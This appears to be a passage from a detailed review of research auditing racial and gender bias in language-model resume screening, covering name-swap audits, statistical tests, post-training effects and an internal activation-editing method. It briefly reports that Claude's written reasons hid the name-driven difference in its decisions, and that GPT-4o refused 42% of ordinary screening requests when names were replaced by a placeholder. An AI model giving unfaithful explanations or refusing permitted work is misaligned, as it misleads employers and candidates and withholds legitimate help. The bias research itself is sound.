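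By this measure, the first LLaMA model showed racial bias in about 80% of occupations, while later LLaMA models did about as well as GPT-4. Each coefficient below is the average difference in score, on the 1–10 scale, for a Black-coded name compared with a White-coded one.

| Model | Jobs where White workers are overrepresented | Jobs with a proportional share | Jobs where White workers are underrepresented |
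|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | −0.017 | +0.001 | +0.117 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | +0.007 | −0.016 | +0.146 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0 | +0.014 | 0 |
| Yi-34B | −0.035 | +0.019 | 0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros mean only that any effect was too small to remain after the lasso penalty, and Iso and colleagues don't state how strong the penalty was. An and colleagues found a gap of 0.3 points on a scale of 100 between Black and White men, equivalent to about 0.03 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A lasso could easily remove an effect of that size, particularly with only 800 scores per occupation, all from the same ten pairs. The two studies' results for GPT-3.5 are therefore compatible.

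Some of the apparent progress in fairness over time may also come from models getting better at reading resumes. LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Yi-34B and the first Mistral model were barely better than chance at telling good matches from bad ones. A model that can't do the task produces more or less arbitrary scores, and a regression on arbitrary scores will turn up some name effects by accident. The largest coefficients in the table favour Black-coded names, and the older models show no consistent direction, which is roughly what noise would look like. Mistral 7B v0.2 is a counterexample, since it matched resumes fairly well and still had surviving coefficients for race.

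The names are the study's biggest flaw. Iso and colleagues generated them with a software library that makes up names by country, and for the Black group they used Zulu names from South Africa and Twi names from Ghana. Names like Thembeka Fanisa-Bukhosini and Kwaku Tawia-Anokye suggest African immigrants, whereas the other audits studied African American applicants. Three of the 20 Black-coded names also begin with "Dr.", which none of the American or British names do, and a model might well give a doctor a higher score. Some names are listed under the wrong gender, such as Joanna Ntiamoa among the men and Benjamin Nyantakyi among the women, which makes any gender preference harder to detect.

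Iso and colleagues also varied the applicant's college. In the newest models, graduates of historically Black colleges such as Howard University scored about the same as graduates of Harvard and other Ivy League universities. But the effects of education faded less steadily from version to version than those of names. The share of occupations in which education had an effect rose from 20% in LLaMA-3 to 40% in LLaMA-3.1.

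### What could produce the disagreement

GPT-3.5 is the only model that all four studies tested, so its results are the easiest to compare.

| Study | Task | Applications | Effect of Black-associated names on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Rank eight resumes | Nearly identical, written by GPT-4 | Least often first for a financial analyst; no significant group differences for two other jobs |
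| An and colleagues | Score one resume from 0 to 100 | Randomly generated, entry-level | −0.30 points for men, +0.16 for women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate one application from 1 to 5 | Real teaching applications with interviews | Slightly higher ratings |
| Iso and colleagues | Score one match from 1 to 10 | Real resumes in 40 occupations | Almost none |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and Gaebler and colleagues used the one from January 2024. But there is evidence that version differences don't fully explain why audits reach different answers. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, a later audit of ChatGPT, describes two earlier studies of resume screening that used the same version of ChatGPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

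The audits may have disagreed partly because they gave the models different tasks. A model that scores resumes one at a time can give two equally good applicants 80 points each, but a model that has to rank eight nearly identical resumes cannot give ties, so even a faint association with a name could decide who comes first. This would explain why Bloomberg found one group winning twice as often as another while An and colleagues found differences of a point or two in hiring rates. It would not by itself explain why the direction of the bias differed, since ranking should magnify whatever preference the model already has. A preregistered experiment from 2026 later compared rating and ranking directly in five models.

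Some of the conflict between An and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues could come from how they grouped applicants. Gaebler and colleagues estimated one effect for race and one for gender, without checking whether the effect of race differed between men and women. If GPT-3.5 rated Black women much higher than White women and Black men a little lower than White men, their method would show a modest preference for Black applicants. An and colleagues found differences in the same directions, but with a smaller advantage for Black women. Gaebler and colleagues could settle this by comparing their ratings for each combination of race and gender.

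The audits also cover different occupations. The groups favored in Bloomberg's experiment changed from job to job, so an audit of teaching jobs can't be expected to match an audit of financial analyst jobs. An and colleagues found a consistent pattern across 20 jobs, but all of them were entry-level. Bloomberg used 100 names per group, Gaebler and colleagues used 20, and Iso and colleagues used five for each gender and country. Using a different set of White-associated names reversed Wilson and Caliskan's result for embedding models, but no one has tested whether swapping name lists between these four studies would do the same.

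The robustness checks rule out a few explanations, at least for GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the interview transcripts, the written summary or the school district, and An and colleagues' result doesn't depend on leaving out the job posting. But each group only tested variations of its own design. Gaebler and colleagues never asked a model to rank teachers against each other, and An and colleagues never scored a real resume. The task, names, resumes, occupations and outcome all differ between any two of the studies, so a difference in results could come from any of them or from several together.

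Separating them would take an experiment that changes one element at a time. For example, a single version of GPT-3.5 could rate and then rank the Texas applications with Bloomberg's names. A later comparison of fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026 took the reverse approach, keeping the design fixed and changing only the model.

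## Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026: a small gap that changed direction

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the same hiring task and compared how often each one accepted White-named and Black-named versions of the same candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, accepted the White-named versions 2.12 percentage points more often. All thirteen later models accepted the Black-named versions more often, though for four of them the difference could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the gap, but they did not test that explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model from before the reversal, and it may not date from 2023.

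### One task for every model

Gao and colleagues started with 6,007 entry-level US job postings from Revelio Labs, a company that collects labour-market data. They sampled the postings to match the mix of large employers in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, and identified entry-level jobs by words in the title such as "analyst" or "assistant". They built four pairs of candidate profiles for each posting. Dropping incomplete records left 6,006 postings and 24,024 pairs.

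The two profiles in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, and differ only in first name and surname. Each profile is a short record with labelled fields rather than a full resume. The job posting lists no duties or requirements, so the model has little information for judging whether the candidate suits the job. The posting also doesn't describe the firm, and other audits have found pro-Black gaps that depend on such context.

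The table gives the race results. A positive gap favours White-named candidates. The last column is the McNemar test statistic, calculated from the two columns before it. Values above 3.84 are significant, as in the two-group top-share test.

| Model | Listed release | Callback rate | Callback gap (points) | Pairs where only the White-named profile passed | Pairs where only the Black-named profile passed | McNemar statistic |
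|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 185.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 143.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 1.6 |
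| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | 4.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | 27.7 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 46.8 |
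| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 104.3 |

A model's answers can depend on names even when its overall gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers within 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396, but the differences almost cancelled out. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers within only 547 pairs, but nearly two-thirds of those favoured the Black-named candidate.

Some of the changed answers may have nothing to do with names, because a model running on a company's servers can give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero. Gao and colleagues treat the answers as deterministic and don't report rerunning identical profiles to check. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so they would add to both columns of counts without creating a gap.

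### McNemar's test on GPT-3.5-turbo

McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no answers. It ignores pairs in which both candidates got the same answer, because those pairs can't show a preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that excludes 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In each of the remaining 1,396 pairs, only one candidate passed, the White-named candidate in 953 and the Black-named candidate in 443.

The callback gap is the difference between those counts as a share of all pairs:

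callback gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

The test statistic compares the same difference with the number of pairs that disagreed:

statistic = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by about 37. They differ by 510, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

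The result depends heavily on the sample size. With 240 pairs instead of 24,024, similar proportions would give roughly 10 disagreements in favour of the White-named candidate and 4 in favour of the Black-named one. The gap would be 2.5 points, slightly larger than the real one, but the statistic would be 1.8 and the auditor would report no significant difference.

If none of the fourteen models had any preference, the probability of at least one significant result would still be about 50%. Gao and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests and raises the cut-off from 3.84 to about 8.5. The pro-Black results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are then no longer significant. The other seven pro-Black results and the one pro-White result remain significant by a wide margin.

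McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't, because each posting supplies four. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings 2,000 times and got a 95% interval of +1.82 to +2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. They did not resample names, although the same names recur throughout the 24,024 pairs, so an unusual name could have shifted some of the gaps. But every model judged the same profiles, so the choice of names alone can't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was in the opposite direction from the others'.

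### A certain gap that passes the four-fifths rule

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates. If that is the average for both groups, it accepted about 92.1% of the White-named candidates and 89.9% of the Black-named ones:

impact ratio = 89.9 ÷ 92.1 = 0.98

None of the fourteen models comes close to falling below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest ratio, about 0.93, and it accepted White-named candidates less often. GPT-3.5-turbo would have fallen below 0.8 only if it had accepted fewer than 73.7% of the Black-named candidates, a gap of more than 18 points. But with the same number of disagreements, a gap of 0.32 points would have been statistically significant.

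Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a gap small enough to pass the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is clearly statistically significant. Whether it is practically significant depends on how the employer uses the answers. The model accepts 91% of applicants, so it screens out few people, but it rejects 10.1% of Black-named candidates and 7.9% of White-named ones, which makes Black-named candidates about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

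The high callback rate also complicates the comparison with human employers. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo as reproducing the pro-White gap from field experiments, and its gap is close to the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues measured. On other measures of the same results, whether the model or the employers show the stronger preference depends on the measure used.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | Employers in the Kline experiment |
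|---|---|---|
| Callback gap | +2.12 points | +2.1 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio, White to Black | 1.30 | 1.12 |

The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. For GPT-3.5-turbo they are 11.6 to 1 for White-named candidates and 8.9 to 1 for Black-named ones, which gives an odds ratio of 1.30. The model looks fairer than the employers by impact ratio but worse by odds ratio. The odds ratio is probably the better guide to how strongly a screener responds to names when it accepts nearly everyone, since few candidates are borderline. Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point preference for Black-named candidates has an odds ratio of 1.13, so it is weaker by this measure than GPT-3.5-turbo's 2-point preference for White-named ones.

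The same difficulty affects comparisons between the models, whose callback rates run from 13% to 91% on identical profiles. An auditor could avoid this by recording the probability that each model assigns to "yes" instead of its answer, then accepting the top quarter of candidates for every model, so that the models are compared at the same callback rate. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, recorded these probabilities when they tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

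Some of the callback rates also look wrong. Gao and colleagues ran a second test for gender, using profiles built by the same procedure, so each model's overall callback rate should have been about the same in both tests. The two rates were within 3 points of each other for nine of the thirteen models in the gender test. But GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The rate went from 48% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 42% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the largest pro-Black gap. Gao and colleagues don't explain these shifts. GPT-oss-120b writes out its reasoning before answering, so the 200-token limit on replies may have cut some off before the yes or no. The paper doesn't report how many replies failed.

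### How old is the 2023 model?

The claim that the gap reversed between 2023 and 2024 depends entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. It is the only early model, so we can't tell a change over time from a quirk of that model. Gao and colleagues list its release date as May 2023, but that date is doubtful because OpenAI has sold several versions under the same name, and Gao and colleagues don't specify which one they tested.

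They reached their models through three services that resell access, including OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *OpenAI* page lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as released on 28 May 2023, which is probably where the date in the table came from. But that date belongs to the listing's name, and the model behind it may be newer. In *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), OpenAI announced a new version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and said it would automatically move customers who used the plain name to that version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* documentation, the plain name still points there. OpenRouter's prices, $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, also match OpenAI's prices for the new version.

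So the panel's only "2023" model was probably a version from early 2024. It would still be the oldest of the fourteen, since Claude 3 Haiku came out in March 2024, but the models could no longer be divided into 2023 and later.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which slightly favoured Black applicants in their audit. If Gao and colleagues tested the same version, it favoured White-named candidates in their audit, and a difference in audit design would be enough to reverse the direction of the gap.

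Other models from 2023 do not show a pro-White preference either. Gaebler and colleagues' audit, in which most models favoured Black applicants, included Claude 2 and Claude Instant. Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, from job offers to loans and visas. When the prompt stated the person's race, Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for Black people than for White people. When only a name suggested race, the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Few of these decisions concerned hiring, so they are only indirect evidence about resume screening.

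A second entry in the table is wrong. Gao and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 under October 2024, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model is dated October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page lists its release date as 15 October 2025. Anthropic announced a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in October 2024, so the error could be in the name instead of the date. Either way, the model is newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, and the error doesn't affect the overall change of direction.

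It matters more for the last step in Gao and colleagues' account, in which models moved from a pro-Black preference towards neutrality as post-training matured. With Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned to its correct year, the average gap was −1.03 points for the 2024 models, −0.53 for 2025 and −0.86 for 2026. The newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest pro-Black gap in the panel. OpenAI's models did move towards neutrality between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a general trend. Gao and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, so its near-zero gap may not hold for an employer who leaves it on.

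### Testing the post-training explanation

Gao and colleagues hypothesise that models first learn pro-White patterns from ordinary text, and that post-training later pushed them the other way. They cite the results for gender as supporting evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points and two had no detectable preference. They also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated, as expected if they share a cause, but the correlation across the thirteen models is only about 0.31 and falls to roughly zero (−0.07) without GPT-3.5-turbo.

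A direct test requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten such pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*. They wrote resumes for 177 occupations, showed each model two candidates with different qualifications, and asked it to pick one. They used a regression to separate the effect of race from the effects of education, experience, grades and skills.

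Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the preference for Black candidates by 413%. The percentage is large because the preference started close to zero. A model choosing between otherwise identical Black and White candidates would pick the Black candidate about 50.5% of the time before post-training and about 52.4% afterwards.

Post-training moved the models in the direction that Gao and colleagues propose, which supports half of the hypothesis. But the models already leaned very slightly towards Black candidates, so post-training strengthened that preference rather than reversing a preference for White candidates.

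Even the strengthening may not be specific to race. Before post-training, the models hardly responded to qualifications and chose almost at random. Post-training made them far more responsive to everything, and the weights on the various qualifications rose by 235% to 352%. It is therefore fairer to compare the weight on race with the weights on qualifications. By Wang and colleagues' coefficients, being Black was worth 0.20 years of work experience before post-training and 0.24 years after it, a difference of about two weeks. Measured against grades, the advantage grew by nearly half, so there was some increase beyond the general one, but it was much smaller than 413%.

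Wang and colleagues also examined the internal signals of Olmo-3-32B, a model whose training data is public. They changed one candidate's stated race from White to Black and measured how much this shifted those signals towards choosing that candidate. Post-training increased the shift, especially in the later stages of processing. This makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of the regression, but it doesn't identify which training examples were responsible.

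The experiment differs from Gao and colleagues' audit in ways that limit how far it can explain their results. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race outright, in a block of personal information next to gender and disability status. Stated race affected Claude 2.0's responses much more than names did, and the same may be true of other models. Training a model to be careful when a prompt mentions race might have little effect when the only clue is a first name. The matched models are also recent. Ordinary text from 2024 and 2025 probably includes a good deal of writing by earlier chat models, so a model trained on it may have picked up some of their habits before its own post-training began. An older model could have behaved differently at that stage.

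Researchers outside OpenAI cannot run the before-and-after comparison on GPT-3.5-turbo, because OpenAI has not released the version from before post-training. But Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B both date from 2023, and anyone can download them with and without post-training. Running them on Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs would take little compute. If the post-trained versions favoured White-named candidates as GPT-3.5-turbo did, the case for a change between generations would be much stronger, and comparing them with the versions without post-training would show whether the preference arose before or during post-training.

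## Adding company details: gaps that simple tests miss, and attempts to remove them

The prompts in Gao and colleagues' audit named the employer but didn't describe it, and most of the later models preferred Black-named candidates by about one percentage point or less. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added text about the company to the prompt and found that models favored Black-named candidates by up to 12 points. The same models had treated the same kind of resumes almost equally with a simpler prompt. Employers could easily paste in such text, so an audit that leaves it out may miss most of the problem. Karvonen and Marks also tried editing the models' internal calculations, which nearly closed the gap in the open models they tested.

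### The same resumes with and without Meta's culture page

Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real resumes for information technology jobs from an earlier audit. For most tests they dropped nine very long ones, leaving 111. They made four versions of each resume, for a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man, with matching pronouns and email addresses. Each model, acting as a screening agent, answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. The 111 resumes give 222 Black–White pairs per prompt, so one changed answer moves the gap in interview rates by almost half a percentage point.

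The simple prompt had no information about the company. In the realistic one, Meta was hiring for mid-level information technology roles in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, and the prompt included a description of Meta's culture from its careers page. Both prompts included an instruction against bias. Karvonen and Marks ran every test with four different versions of this instruction and averaged the results.

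In the table, negative gaps favour Black-named candidates. The odds ratios, calculated from the average acceptance rates, are Black to White, so values above 1 also favour Black-named candidates.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt (points) | Gap, Meta prompt (points) | Accepted, simple | Accepted, Meta | Odds ratio, simple | Odds ratio, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | 87% | 40% | 1.19 | 1.63 |
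| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | 86% | 53% | 0.95 | 1.52 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −1.1 | −8.9 | 84% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.5 | −8.4 | 80% | 49% | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −6.6 | 75% | 59% | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | 93% | 83% | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | 95% | 80% | 1.10 | 1.14 |

With the Meta prompt, all 28 combinations of model and instruction favoured Black-named candidates. Mistral's impact ratio, with White-named candidates as the disadvantaged group, was about 0.75, the only one of the seven models' ratios below the four-fifths threshold. Karvonen and Marks calculated their margins of error as though the four instructions were independent samples, but all four were tested on the same resumes. The true margins could therefore be up to twice as wide, though the largest gaps would still exceed them.

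Part of the increase in the gaps comes from lower acceptance rates. With the simple prompt, the models accepted 75% to 95% of candidates, which limited how large a gap could be. The odds ratio roughly corrects for this. Gemma-2 27B's odds ratio barely changed, so its larger gap mostly reflects stricter screening. But Claude 4 Sonnet's odds ratio of 1.50 with the Meta text would have produced a gap of nearly 5 points even at the simple prompt's acceptance rate, where the actual gap was 1.1 points. The Meta text seems to have made most of the models both stricter and more responsive to names.

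Karvonen and Marks then asked three commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. The gap fell to 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for GPT-4o. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps grew to 7.4, 7.8 and 4.6 points, respectively. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so they used the older Claude.) They conclude that the size of the gap depends unpredictably on the combination of details in the prompt. That is a fair description of Gemini, but GPT-4o's odds ratio was steadier than its gap, at 1.31 with a plain yes or no, 1.27 with reasoning and 1.34 with reasoning and the selective instruction.

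All three models accepted more candidates than they were instructed to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62%, Gemini 47% and GPT-4o 20%. An employer with ten interview slots would still have to rank the candidates who passed.

### Which part of the company text matters?

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was causing the gap. They deleted the page's whole section on accessibility and engagement, which included phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", and retested the commercial models. The gap stayed about the same size. Models also favoured Black candidates when the employer was General Motors, or Palantir hiring in Texas.

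The deleted section therefore wasn't the main cause, but company culture more broadly could still be. Meta's name stayed in the prompt, along with lines such as "Serve everyone". The Palantir text opens with a call for people with a wide range of backgrounds, and the General Motors text lists inclusion among the behaviours the company expects. A fictional company with a bland description would be a cleaner test.

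Karvonen and Marks also don't report adding the company's name, location and culture text one at a time. Gao and colleagues gave their models the firm's name and location and found mostly small gaps. This suggests that those two details aren't enough to produce large gaps, although the audits differ in many other ways. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their "realistic" prompts also lacked a detailed job description. Without a list of requirements, a model has to judge candidates on vaguer grounds such as cultural fit, so names may matter more.

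### The models' written reasons

Employers may not be able to catch a biased decision by reading the model's explanation. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for words related to race and gender and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also found none in the longer reasoning that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote before answering, which they examined for 63 resumes where the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender.

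One of these resumes listed about 20 years of technical experience, mostly in the military. Claude described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the resume carried the name Tamika Williams, but cited the same military background as a reason for rejection when the name was Todd Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) partly replicated these results on the same collection of resumes, but paired them with job descriptions. The study's software proposed attributes that might affect a decision, wrote two versions of each resume that differed in the attribute, and compared seven models' answers to the two versions. Where a model's answer changed, the software checked whether its reasoning cited the attribute. All the race effects listed in the paper favour Black candidates, by 2.7 to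 5.1 points. The models include several that Karvonen and Marks didn't test, such as GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which strengthens the evidence that the bias favours Black candidates. The effect sizes are probably too high, because the paper lists only effects that reached significance.

Arcuschin and colleagues did find reasoning that mentioned race. In one version of their race test, they set aside the results for six of the seven models because more than 30% of responses cited race, counting even remarks that race was not a factor. They didn't set aside any results for the versions labelled as name cues. This fits the earlier finding if models tend to leave race out of their reasons when only a name suggests it. But the 30% limit still allows a fair number of mentions, so it is safer to say that models rarely mention race in these versions than that they never do.

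*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* reports a similar mismatch for 11 kinds of bias in five models. The correlation between bias in the written reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Comparing a model's answers across names is a much better check than reading its written reasoning.

### Anti-bias instructions

Telling a model not to discriminate is easy, and at first it looked effective. Tamkin and colleagues added such instructions to paragraph-long decision questions for Claude 2.0. Two worked especially well: one said that discrimination was illegal, and the other asked the model to imagine a version of the profile with the protected characteristics removed. They reduced the average effect of seven demographic characteristics to about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%. The answers still correlated at about 92% with the originals,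 so the model hadn't just started giving everyone the same answer. But they also found that rewriting the questions in a different style could change the size of the effect about as much as changing the instruction, an early sign that the success might not carry over to other prompts.

Karvonen and Marks used four instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, explicitly forbids discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. With the Meta text, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under this instruction, compared with 13 to 15 points under the other three. Gemini's gap under the same instruction was 10.8 points, close to its largest.

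These results show that the gap can persist despite an instruction. They don't show whether the instructions helped, because every prompt in the reported results included one of the four instructions. The instructions may have reduced a larger gap, made no difference or widened it. The third, for example, asks the model to question job requirements that might exclude protected groups, which could lead a model to judge some candidates more leniently.

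Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, included a test without instructions. They gave two small models short invented job applications and scored how much decisions varied by race for applicants with the same qualifications. Gemma 2B favoured White applicants over Black ones. An instruction not to discriminate raised its bias score from 8.6 to 20.3, and firmer wording made it reject everyone. For Llama 3.2 3B, the first instruction lowered the score from 26.8 to 1.8, but mainly because the model now accepted nearly everyone, so the score alone would have made the instruction look successful. Both models are far smaller than those employers probably use, so the direction of their preference is weak evidence about current screeners.

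A test of larger models found milder failures. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for gender bias on 60 Japanese-format resumes, with instructions to disregard the candidate's name and gender. GPT-4o's preference for women fell from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.07 to 0.13. Overall, the instructions did not meaningfully reduce the bias.

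### Removing the name

Employers can also remove the name before giving the resume to the model. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, nearly all of the preference for women disappeared. This result is almost guaranteed in a name-swap audit, because removing the name makes the two versions practically identical. Their more useful finding was that the placeholder also triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests.

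Karvonen and Marks tested a signal of race that a name filter would not remove. They added a line to anonymised resumes saying the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two colleges in the same cities with mostly White students, Georgetown and Emory. With the Meta text, all four open models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, 2.6 for Gemma-3 27B and 2.3 for Gemma-2 27B.

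A college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Prestige is an unlikely explanation, since US rankings usually place Georgetown and Emory higher. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race is that the internal edit, which they built from unrelated scenarios, removed most of the college gap. But the edit also neutralised gender, and Morehouse is a men's college, so this test does not isolate race. The preference may also depend on the prompt or the model, since the newest models in Iso and colleagues' study scored Howard and Ivy League graduates about the same. In commercial embedding models, race-related activities on a resume worked against Black candidates.

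*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on name-free resumes in Singapore. It added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies as markers of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages. Without the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Resumes with Chinese and Caucasian men's markers generally did best, and those with Indian and Malay markers did worst. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged 6 to 7 points.

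Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so ordinary anonymised resumes may produce smaller gaps. Still, the order of the groups is a reason not to assume current models favour minorities everywhere. Asking for a short rationale didn't reliably reduce the gaps either, and on average they grew slightly, though not significantly.

### How affine concept editing works

Affine concept editing tries to make race irrelevant inside the model, whatever the prompt contains. As a model processes text, each of its stages (layers) represents every token as a vector called an activation. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, developed the method to control when models refuse requests. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and gender. For race, it works like this:

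1. Run the model on short scenarios about White and Black people, and average the activations for each group at each layer. Karvonen and Marks used the scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had released.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the vector to length 1. This is the race direction.
3. Calculate where each group's average lies along that direction, and find the midpoint.
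4. When the model reads a resume, shift every activation along the race direction until it reaches the midpoint.

The last step is

edited activation = activation − (position − midpoint) × race direction

where the position is the sum of the products of the activation's numbers and the direction's numbers.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (6, 8) for White people and (3, 4) for Black people, and every number varies equally, so the division changes nothing. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the race direction is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the White average is 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10 and the Black average is 5, so the midpoint is 7.5. Suppose the model is then given the same resume under three names.

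| Name | Activation | Position | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name | (10, 5) | 10 | (8.5, 3) |
| Black-associated name | (7, 1) | 5 | (8.5, 3) |
| Another Black-associated name | (8, 1) | 5.6 | (9.14, 2.52) |

In the first row, the position is 2.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.5, 2). The first two activations become identical, so nothing the model calculates from them can depend on which of the two names it read. The third also moves to the midpoint but still differs from the others, because that name changes the activation in a way that the difference between the group averages doesn't capture.

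A cruder method sets the position to zero. In the first row, that would change (10, 5) to (4, −3), a shift four times as large. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. Shifting to the midpoint keeps activations closer to values the model normally handles.

### How well the edit worked

Karvonen and Marks edited the four open models and repeated the tests. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to measure how much general ability the models lost.

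| Model | Gap with Meta text (points) | Gap after editing (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 | +0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −10.3 | −0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −3.8 | −0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −2.1 | +0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |

The average gap also fell below 2.5 points in the college test and in a selective test with General Motors as the employer. These averages slightly understate the remaining gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Under individual instructions, the edited models' race gaps reached 3.2 points in the Meta test and 4.5 in the college test, both in favour of White candidates.

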